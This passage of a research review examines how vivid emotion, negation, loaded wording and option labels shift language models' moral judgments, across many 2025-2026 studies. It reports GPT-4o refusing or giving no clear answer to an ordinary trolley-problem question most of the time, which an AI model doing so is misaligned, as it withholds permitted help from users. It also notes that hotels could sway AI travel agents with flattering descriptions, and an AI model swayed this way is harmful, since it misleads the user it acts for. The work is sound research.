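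Their most dramatic example, a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, has the same problem. Adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" moved some models in the GPT-4 and Claude families from never banning the user to always banning them, a shift of 1.0. But sleepless nights and anxiety are harms in themselves, and the phrase is not especially vivid. Spelling out the consequences of a ban also completely reversed some models' verdicts in this dilemma, so a concrete reason to ban may have been enough.

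Vivid descriptions of suffering did not always change the models' judgments. In dilemmas about assisted death, emphasising a patient's agony influenced people's judgments but had little effect on those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that safety training keeps the models' answers on that subject from changing.

### How the person acting feels

The emotion can also belong to the person who acts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 one-line situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet. GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion for each situation and added each one with a short template, such as "Feeling relief, I …" or "Feeling sadness, I …". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

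The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable for a woman to expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims in a group the same emotion. Saim and Jiang counted a reversal when the emotion changed which pair the model rated higher on average.

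| Model | Rating change, positive emotion | Rating change, negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

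The rating changes come from the Reddit situations, and the reversals come from the claims about what people deserve. The more capable models moved less on both. For victims' suffering, Sauter and Schirmer found something closer to the opposite, with models under ten billion parameters shifting about half as much as larger ones.

The rating prompt probably inflated the changes, because it strongly suggested that the ratings should differ. It contained the original situation and both emotional versions, an instruction to consider how much the acceptability "changes with emotions added", and a request for a sentence comparing each version with the original. The study also had no neutral addition, such as "Feeling hungry", to measure how many reversals any extra phrase would cause.

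The emotion words describe the parent's feelings but do not change the harm, since the daughter loses the internet whether her parent is relieved or sad. One of the templates, "Out of [emotion]", also gives a motive, and many moral views judge an act done out of compassion differently from the same act done out of disgust.

The results for individual emotions suggest that the models were responding partly to what the words revealed about the narrator, not just to how cheerful they were. Remorse usually raised the ratings even though it is unpleasant, and relief sometimes lowered them, perhaps because it implies that the narrator expected to get into trouble.

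### Why the two studies disagree about people

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' pattern. Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average acceptability rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so negative emotions slightly raised acceptability.

Four people are too few to support a general claim. The effect of negative emotions ranged from a 0.26-point drop in one person's ratings to a 0.85-point rise in another's. All four gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, as most of the models did. GPT-5.1's ratings changed no more on average than the human ratings did, though they fell with negative emotions.

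Even if this result held with more participants, it would not necessarily conflict with the hostage survey, because the two studies changed different things. Hearing a hostage scream may make someone more willing to act, even if that person doesn't care whether a parent felt sad while switching off the internet. The hostage survey also added suffering only where it gave a reason to break the rule, while a narrator's sadness could count for or against the narrator.

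Whether people see one version of a text or several also matters. Saim and Jiang's raters read all three versions and could see that only an emotion had changed, so they could decide to ignore it. Sauter and Schirmer's participants had no plain version to compare with the emotional one. The preference for a single child that Kogut and Ritov found also disappeared when participants evaluated the options together. To find out whether people and models respond differently to emotional detail, researchers would need many people who each rate only one version of a situation.

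### Unpleasant stories about something else

Shaw and colleagues avoided adding information about the case by using stories unrelated to it. They took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant first-person texts from a psychology database, rewrote them in the second person, and put one before each moral question. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

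The models then chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The clearest results come from cases like this one, where one option is obviously right. The table gives the average probability of choosing the action that follows the moral rule:

| Model | No story | Neutral stories | Unpleasant stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
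| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of more than 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B. About two thirds of that model's fall also occurred with the neutral stories, so unpleasantness can't explain most of it. The stories average 941 characters, and a small model may answer worse after any long, irrelevant passage. Qwen3 4B provides better evidence of an emotional effect, because the neutral stories did not lower its score and the unpleasant ones lowered it by about 12 points. The score of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, fell by about one point.

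When the models judged other people's everyday actions, Qwen3 4B gave "It's wrong" a probability of 17% after a neutral story and 33% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1's probability fell slightly, from 35% to 33%. Photographs had much less effect than stories. Pictures of things like garbage changed the probability by less than two points in the two models given them.

The added words about a drunk man at a station don't change the harm to anyone in the hit-and-run, but they do change the character whose choice the model has to make. The prompt says that "you" had this experience and then asks what you would do, so a model might answer by predicting how someone in a bad mood behaves. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that an earlier experience with a messy roommate "might influence their decision". Prediction is a less natural explanation for the judgments of other people's actions, since those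 questions ask whether an act is wrong.

These stories show that unpleasant text can affect an unrelated judgment, at least in small models. None of the vivid detail is about the victim, so they don't show whether a vivid account of a victim's suffering gets that victim more help.

### Paying more for a longer description

If models give more weight to whatever a text describes at length, a long account of one person's suffering might outweigh a short account of someone else's. The most direct test of length is *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). It had three models choose, on behalf of a user, between pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. From 240 such choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature was worth to a model. For example, club access is worth HK$800 if it makes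 up for a price that is HK$800 higher.

The standard description of the club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues left out these details and said only that the user had access to the club, its value fell by about half for all three models. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

They also lengthened the description of the harbour view to mention "beautiful boats", their "very famous" owners, and sunsets over the water. The value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

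The fourfold increases are less certain than they look, because the original values were unstable. Reversing the order of the two rooms changed GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini's value barely changed, from HK$264 to HK$241, so its near-doubling is the more reliable result.

Much of the added text also gives the guest useful information. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might offer only a lounge, and a guest who likes sunsets has a reason to pay more for a room that faces them. The yachts' famous owners are a weaker reason to pay more. Reusens and colleagues take the results as a warning that hotels could manipulate an AI travel agent with flattering descriptions. This is reasonable because the hotel decides what to mention. But to isolate the effect of length, the study would have needed to add text that contained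 no new information.

Raiyan's models gave almost the same amount after eight full portraits of sick children as after one, so longer text does not always have more influence on judgments about people.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Research on models' internal workings suggests one way that vivid text could affect a judgment. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, for 171 emotion words such as "calm" and "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space for each emotion, which they can use to measure how strongly any new text activates that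 direction.

These emotion directions respond to more than emotional words. One test changed only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The directions' activation changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The directions also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile"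 strengthened.

Vivid detail might work in a similar way. A description of screaming hostages could activate directions for fear or desperation and so make the model more likely to choose a rescue. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test this, since their preference experiment concerned activities for the model itself and they did not compare vivid and plain accounts of the same harm. Sauter and Schirmer came closer. They could strengthen or weaken the effect of emotional detail in Llama 3.1 8B by adjusting its activations, but the direction they used came from pairs of dilemmas and may not represent an emotion.

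Even if the effect does work through emotion directions, the model could still be reacting to harm and not only to wording. The directions responded to a dangerous dose of a painkiller, so they carry some information about how serious a situation is, and they could be good evidence of the hostages' danger.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the directions represent much beyond words. It repeated the story method with static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. These vectors reproduced much of the evidence that a model represents emotion concepts, even for stories that never name the emotion. A story about desperation can leave out the word "desperate" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, which often appear near that word in ordinary text. Directions from the stories did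 better than directions from the emotion words alone, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The replication used new stories, because Anthropic has not released the originals, and it did not address the evidence that the directions change the model's choices. Its result still makes it plausible that "screams" activates a direction for fear because the two words often occur together, regardless of how much anyone is suffering. The painkiller test is evidence against an explanation based purely on word association, because only the dose changed.

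## Rewording that leaves the facts the same

Suppose you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured in the road. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and you decide whether to give it. In a second version, the friend will kill the deer unless you object, and you decide whether to object. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions, a quick death or more suffering, but doing nothing leads to suffering in the first and to a quick death in the second.

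Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, put this pair of questions and 217 others to language models, asking each question separately. The answers to a pair can combine in four ways:

| Have your friend do it? | Stop your friend? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both versions | Consistent |
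| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

Omission bias is a preference for inaction that persists even when a choice is reworded so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. In one pair of scenarios, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients. In the first version, Llama 3.1 70B would not report the colleague, so the patients keep their medicine. In the second, a report is about to go in and the model would not withdraw it, so the patients lose their medicine.

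Lee and colleagues calculate the share of pairs with omission bias, the share with action bias and the share with consistent answers, which add up to 100%. The share of "no" answers in the last column follows from these, since each consistent pair contains exactly one "no".

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | Answers that are "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 77% |
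| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 42% |

These rates help distinguish random inconsistency from a systematic bias toward one answer. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, would be consistent in half of the pairs, and its inconsistent pairs would split evenly between two "no" answers and two "yes" answers. Gemma 3 12B answered 122 pairs inconsistently, and 120 of those had two "no" answers, a split that chance can't explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest rate of omission bias in the table, but it favors "yes", with two "yes" answers in 47 pairs and two "no" answers in 13.

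Lee and colleagues also tested five other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6 showed omission bias in 18% to 25% of pairs and almost no action bias. GPT-4o showed omission bias in 6% of pairs and action bias in 9%, while Grok 4.3 showed them in 12% and 15%. Because these two models were inconsistent about equally often in each direction, their inconsistencies may be mostly random.

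The scenarios were chosen to bring out the bias, so these rates are higher than a typical set of dilemmas would give. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs based on deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer each pair as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the 218 pairs in which at least two consistently preferred opposite outcomes. The eight models in the table showed omission bias 30% of the time on average on these pairs, and about 17% of the time on a random sample of the same size from all 657. For the five other models, the average was 17% on the selected pairs and 7.5% on the random sample.

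Answering "no" to both versions is also not always a mistake. Someone may think it wrong to order a killing and still see no duty to prevent a friend from carrying one out. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that acting is better than not acting, or the reverse. The second version of the story also adds the fact that a competent friend has decided the deer should die. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of this role because a model might answer "no" out of obedience, but a model may also reasonably give weight to a friend's decision.

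### Inaction or the word "no"

In all of these questions, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that favours inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, had already measured the two tendencies separately. In one of their examples, you have a job you hate but that helps a lot of people. A model biased toward inaction stays in the job whether the question is "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?", while a model biased toward "no" answers "no" to both, so it stays in the first version and leaves in the second.

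*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes several experiments. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Respect for rules against lying or killing therefore can't fully explain the preference. The models also leaned towards answering "no", and rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation.

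In the second experiment, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent forms and recruited 474 new participants. The models showed both tendencies again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

The third experiment used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate. People and four models judged whether it was wrong to do something, and then whether it was wrong not to, which showed how far their answers leaned towards "yes" or "no". According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. A fourth experiment looked for the source of these tendencies in the models' training.

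Another result reported by 404 Media shows how a preference for inaction can combine with a moral preference. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Averaged over both versions, the models chose it about 75% of the time, so they favoured helping overall, but how often they did so depended on whether it required action.

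These are good experiments, although the models date from 2024 and, as Lee and colleagues point out, the test of omission bias uses only 13 pairs of vignettes. The bias towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. Human survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the same tendency and instead found a bias towards "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

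### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether adding the word "not" to a proposal changes whether models endorse an action. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal of the form "They should do it" or "They should not do it". Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the first and disagreement with the second as endorsing the action, and collected 30 answers to each version.

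Four small models, with one to four billion parameters, disagreed with the proposal 76% of the time when it said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". Adding "not" made almost no difference to how often they disagreed on average, but the researchers had to count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so apparent endorsement rose from 24% to 77%.

A model can coherently disagree with both proposals, because an action may be permissible without being something people *should* do. Elkins and Chun considered this and had people classify a sample of the answers in more detail. Only one of 198 labels was an explicit judgment that the action was permissible, so this distinction probably explains very little. They also found that the simple agree/disagree count overstated real endorsement by 38%, and that in 13% of the answers the reasoning contradicted the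 stated decision.

Elkins and Chun repeated part of the test with the temperature at zero, and the sensitivity to wording did not fall, so random sampling isn't the cause. The commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier than the small ones, but the negation still affected them. Agreement between models fell from 73% on the "should" version to 59% on the "should not" version.

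The researchers score each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings. Like Lukk's averages, this score doesn't show the direction of a change, and random variation inflates it. Two of the wordings also mention the action's goal, so the wordings differ in more than polarity. The separate rates for "should" and "should not" are therefore better evidence.

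### Loaded words and survival figures

Negation keeps nearly all of a sentence, but other tests rewrite the description more freely, which makes it harder to be sure that the facts stay the same. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each one in three ways: using value-laden language, stressing the short or long term, or making one option more vivid. Across three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the rewriting changed an average of 28.6% of decisions.

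Hwang and colleagues also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed a decision. Averaging their results for the three models gives these figures:

| Type of rewriting | Decisions changed by the rewriting | Decisions changed by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden language | 41% | 20% |
| Short or long term | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid phrasing | 13% | 15% |

In these small models, paraphrasing the text is therefore enough to produce nearly two thirds of the headline figure. Vivid phrasing changed slightly fewer decisions than a paraphrase did, but it caused more changes in which the probabilities also moved substantially (about 10% of decisions, compared with 6%), so it may have had some effect.

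The rewriting always favoured the option that the model had originally rejected. The results therefore show how easily deliberate rewording can change a decision, and would overstate how often decisions change when wording varies by chance in ordinary use.

Some of the rewriting also changes more than the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which is close to euphemism and drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. A model that becomes less likely to remove the post may simply be judging it as described. Text that places one consequence "right now" and another "months from now" adds information about time. In triage, where minutes can matter, these additions changed between 55% and 79% of decisions, while paraphrases changed between 12.5% and 42%. An automated check rated the rewritten texts highly for preserving the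 facts, but these examples suggest that its ratings were too high.

Descriptions that give survival figures in one version and death figures in the other avoid this problem, because the two figures are arithmetically equivalent. There is less evidence from models here. Elkins and Chun cite earlier work by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz as showing that language models share human framing effects. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-4 and human doctors showed the framing effect in a lung cancer case, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. These models are long out of date. A convincing test of a current model would also need a story and numbers that aren't in the textbooks.

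### When the labels decide

Some of the moral preferences reported for language models depend on how the researchers labelled the options. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, reported that models mostly prefer saving more lives and put people before pets, and that Llama 2 and PaLM 2 departed furthest from human preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the Llama 2 result almost exactly. When they changed the labels on the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

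With the new labels, Llama 2 chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer. A model that ignores the scenarios shouldn't appear to have preferences about them, so Oh and Demberg checked how the original program arranged the options. Case 1 spared the larger group in 75% of the relevant scenarios.

This imbalance has a large effect on the scores. Suppose a model always answers "Case 1" without considering the victims. It will spare the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller group 25% of the time, for a score of 0.5 (people score about 0.6). If it always answers "Case 2", it will score −0.5 and appear to prefer more deaths.

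Takemoto also co-wrote the study that tested 52 models, in which GPT-4 scored above 0.9 and two models scored −0.3. If that test had the same imbalance, a tendency to choose one label could explain the negative scores but not GPT-4's, because such a tendency can't raise the score above 0.5.

Oh and Demberg balanced the options and gave four models each scenario in 16 formats. Some formats swapped the labels or the order, and others changed the punctuation or asked which case was better "for you". Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.61% of scenarios. Llama 3 8B did so for 1.28%, and the other two did so for almost none.

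Requiring 16 identical answers is a strict test, though. On average, each new format changed about 21% of the larger model's answers. If those changes were spread evenly and independently over the scenarios, only about 3% of scenarios would get the same answer every time. The actual figure is four times higher, so some judgments must be much more stable than others. Llama 3.1 70B gave the most consistent answers when the choice was between saving more or fewer lives, or between people and pets. All the models were also much more reliable when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

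Oh and Demberg conclude that models lack the ability to reason morally in these dilemmas, which goes further than their evidence. When a model's answers follow the label, they are weak evidence of how well or badly it reasons about morality. Oh and Demberg are right that researchers can't infer preferences from a single format, and some of the old Llama 2 findings should be discarded.

Rewording a trolley problem also changed GPT-4o's answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that o1-mini, which reasons before answering, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time. It said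 "yes" every time when Himmelreich described the situation in full, and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

The 14% "yes" rate was misleading because GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, so it didn't often say "no" either. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training that reacts when a user seems to be asking for advice about killing someone. A researcher who counts only "yes" answers would mistake those refusals for a moral objection.

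Some of the prompts differ in meaning, so different answers to them aren't necessarily inconsistent. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a person can coherently answer "yes" to "Is it permissible?" and "no" to "Should I?" In the footbridge version, where saving the five requires pushing someone to their death, GPT-4o mini said "yes" 7% of the time to "Should I?" and 92% of the time to the question about permissibility. That gap is suspiciously large, but the difference in meaning may explain part of it. The change from naming the trolley problem to describing it is better evidence of inconsistency, because both prompts ask what the user should do.

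Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed even when the wording did not. The model answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same settings and listed model version. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. Researchers who test two wordings on different days could easily mistake a shift like this for a framing effect, so they need to test both wordings together.

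### Separating the judgment from the answer

A yes/no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options, and a model might favor any of the three. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them independently in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using dilemmas partly taken from Cheung and colleagues. This is the best available design for distinguishing a systematic bias from random instability and from a real moral view.

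Huang starts by asking whether the model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when support means answering "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when support means answering "no". Then:

- judgment = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1
- pull towards "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Suppose a model supports an action 30% of the time when supporting it means answering "yes", and 90% of the time when it means answering "no". Its judgment is 0.2, which is mildly favourable, and its pull is −0.6, which is strongly towards "no". A model that answers at random supports the action half the time under each wording, so both numbers are zero. Averaging over enough repetitions cancels out random instability but leaves any systematic pull.

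The same formulas apply to the "should" and "should not" results. The small models' rates of 24% and 77% give an average judgment of 0.01 and a pull of −0.53. Their answers showed almost no overall leaning for or against the actions, although strong leanings in opposite directions on different dilemmas could have cancelled out.

In Huang's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.91, close to the limit of −1. It usually answered "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. Huang also swapped the order of the options, which split the pull into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for its position. Some of this model's trials produced no usable answer, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The same model gave inconsistent answers to only about 18% of Lee and colleagues' pairs, so the pull also depends heavily on the questions.

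GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning set to none, has a pull of −0.08 in ordinary yes/no questions. This is too small to distinguish from zero, so the model would pass a standard test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B and varied which label meant agreement, Luna showed a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever was proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. Two opposite pulls may have cancelled out in the yes/no version.

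Every model had at least one measurable bias, but the kind and direction varied, so the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in four older models doesn't hold for all models. Huang's estimates each use at most 18 dilemmas and don't correct for the number of comparisons. Small biases therefore deserve little weight, but the largest are too big for these limitations to matter.

A model can also have a strong pull that rarely shows. Huang models the probability of supporting an action as

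*p*± = σ((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)

where *θ* is the model's own view of the action, from −1 to 1, *m* is the strength of the pull, *s* sets how gradually the answer changes as the view changes, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. If the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), it supports the action 82% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. If it is strongly in favour (*θ* = 0.9), the figures are 99.8% and 95%. The pull is the same in both cases, but the second dilemma hides it. This probably helps to explain why Lee and colleagues found more omission bias in contested scenarios, and why Oh and Demberg's models were steadier when one option killed nobody.

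Huang measured *θ* without a yes/no question by asking models to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The 24 versions of the question differed in the scale, the wording and whether high numbers meant good or bad. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent across these versions, with a typical spread of about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. They were much steadier than yes/no answers, although ratings were a poor guide to the size of a sum of money in Marks and Vollberg's experiment.

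Huang also let most of the models answer in their own words and had two other models classify the decisions. The classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers and agreed with each other 99.3% of the time. The decisions matched the ratings closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The models' judgments about the dilemmas seem fairly stable, but forcing a "yes" or "no" answer can badly distort them.

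The ratings might be stable partly because the dilemmas are well known. Huang also changed only the question, not the story, so ratings that stayed the same when the scale was reversed could still change if the story described the same deaths in different words.

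## What makes the effects larger or smaller

The size of an effect depends partly on how researchers ask the question. The models in Huang's tests rated dilemmas fairly consistently but often contradicted themselves when they had to answer "yes" or "no". The size of an effect also depends on the model's training and size, whether it reasons before answering, and what else the prompt contains.

A smaller effect is not always an improvement, since a model that gave $3 in response to every appeal would show no identifiable victim effect. A remedy has to keep the model's judgments the same when only the framing or vividness changes, while still letting them change when the relevant facts do. Most published tests of remedies measure only whether judgments stay the same.

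### Before and after instruction tuning

Raiyan argues that instruction tuning amplifies the identifiable victim effect. The main evidence is Llama 3 70B, where the effect was *d* = 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the tuned one. The change in dollars was small. The base model gave named children 86 cents more than statistical victims, and the tuned model gave them 99 cents more. Most of the rise in *d* comes from the tuned model's answers varying less. Dividing each gap by its *d* gives a spread of about $1.83 before tuning and 72 cents after. At a temperature of 0.7, the only setting with separate results for both versions, the gaps were 75 cents before tuning and 80 cents after.

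The tuned model gave every named child $5, the most allowed, so a higher limit might have revealed a larger gap. The existing results show that tuning made Llama more generous and more uniform, but they are only weak evidence that it made the model more partial to named children.

The claim also rests on this one pair of models. Raiyan's other pair, the 8B versions of Llama 3, gave no usable comparison. Raiyan also cites the large effect in GPT-OSS-120B and its absence in GPT-OSS-20B, but both models are tuned, and they differ in size. Tuning also can't be enough to produce the effect, since two heavily tuned models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave no more to named children than to statistical victims.

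Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning in their fourth experiment. They similarly concluded that two other biases, omission bias and the bias towards "no", probably arise when developers tune models to be chatbots. This is plausible, because human raters may reward caution when a user asks about killing or lying, and a cautious answer is often "no". But tuning doesn't bias every model in the same direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured "yes" in the omission-bias test, and Huang found biases in both directions among tuned models. To settle the question, researchers would need copies of several models saved before and after each stage of tuning.

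### What the training text emphasises

Researchers can also train models themselves on text they control. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, did this with writing about animals, testing ten features of writing on two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. For each feature, they trained one copy of each model on 100 short passages that had it and another on 100 matched passages that lacked it. In one pair, the animal a worker finds in a ventilation shaft is either "trembling, frightened" or "motionless". They repeated this with five random seeds, for 200 trained copies in total.

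They then gave each copy 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two ready-made answers. One answer took the animals' side. The other acknowledged the same concern, in nearly the same vocabulary, but reached a different conclusion. The score is the average log-probability per word (or part of a word) of the first answer minus that of the second. Before any training, Llama scored 0.77 and Mistral 0.59, so both already favoured the animals. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with a feature than after training on passages without it:

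| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary ("cruel", "wrong") | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Emotion words | +0.17 | +0.04 (within chance) |
| Severe harm | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| First-person viewpoint | 0.00 | No reliable effect |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Hedging ("may", "possibly") | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Emotion words and sensory detail both make a text more vivid, but they had opposite effects. The sensory passages mostly describe the scene rather than anyone's suffering. In one, a worker feels the cold steel of the vent and hears claws scraping on metal. The result therefore doesn't show that vivid accounts of suffering weaken a model's concern.

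Most of the trained copies of Llama scored below the original model, including the one trained on emotion words. Training on emotional passages mainly preserved a preference that training on unemotional ones weakened.

The statistics in this study are weaker than 200 training runs might suggest, because all five seeds used the same 100 passages, and a new set might give different results. The test also measures a general attitude to animals, so it can't show whether training on emotional text makes a model give more weight to emotional descriptions later, or whether the same features matter in writing about people.

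### Larger and newer models

Larger models are usually more consistent when only the wording changes. Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, using pairs of scenarios in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. In every family, the larger model answered more pairs consistently, by 38 percentage points in Llama and about 20 in Gemma and Qwen. All three larger models showed action bias in less than 5% of pairs, so they had not simply replaced a bias toward inaction with one toward action. Other results fit this pattern. In Elkins and Chun's tests, adding "not" to a proposal disrupted the smallest models' answers most, and unrelated unpleasant stories hardly affected GPT-4.1.

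The trend reverses when the new text describes a victim's suffering. In the experiment by Sauter and Schirmer, emotional detail shifted small models (those with fewer than ten billion parameters) by an average of 4.6 percentage points and larger open models by 9.2 points. The second figure is rough because only four of the open models were that large. The larger models were more decisive about the plain versions, so indecision does not explain their bigger shifts. Their probability of breaking the rule was between 40% and 60% in about 6% of dilemmas, compared with 17% for the small models.

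Both trends could have the same cause. A model that interprets text more accurately should identify when two sentences state the same fact, and also that screams on a recording mean someone may be in danger now. If so, larger models improve on both invariance and responsiveness. The hostage dilemmas can't confirm this because they don't separate the emotion from the information it carries.

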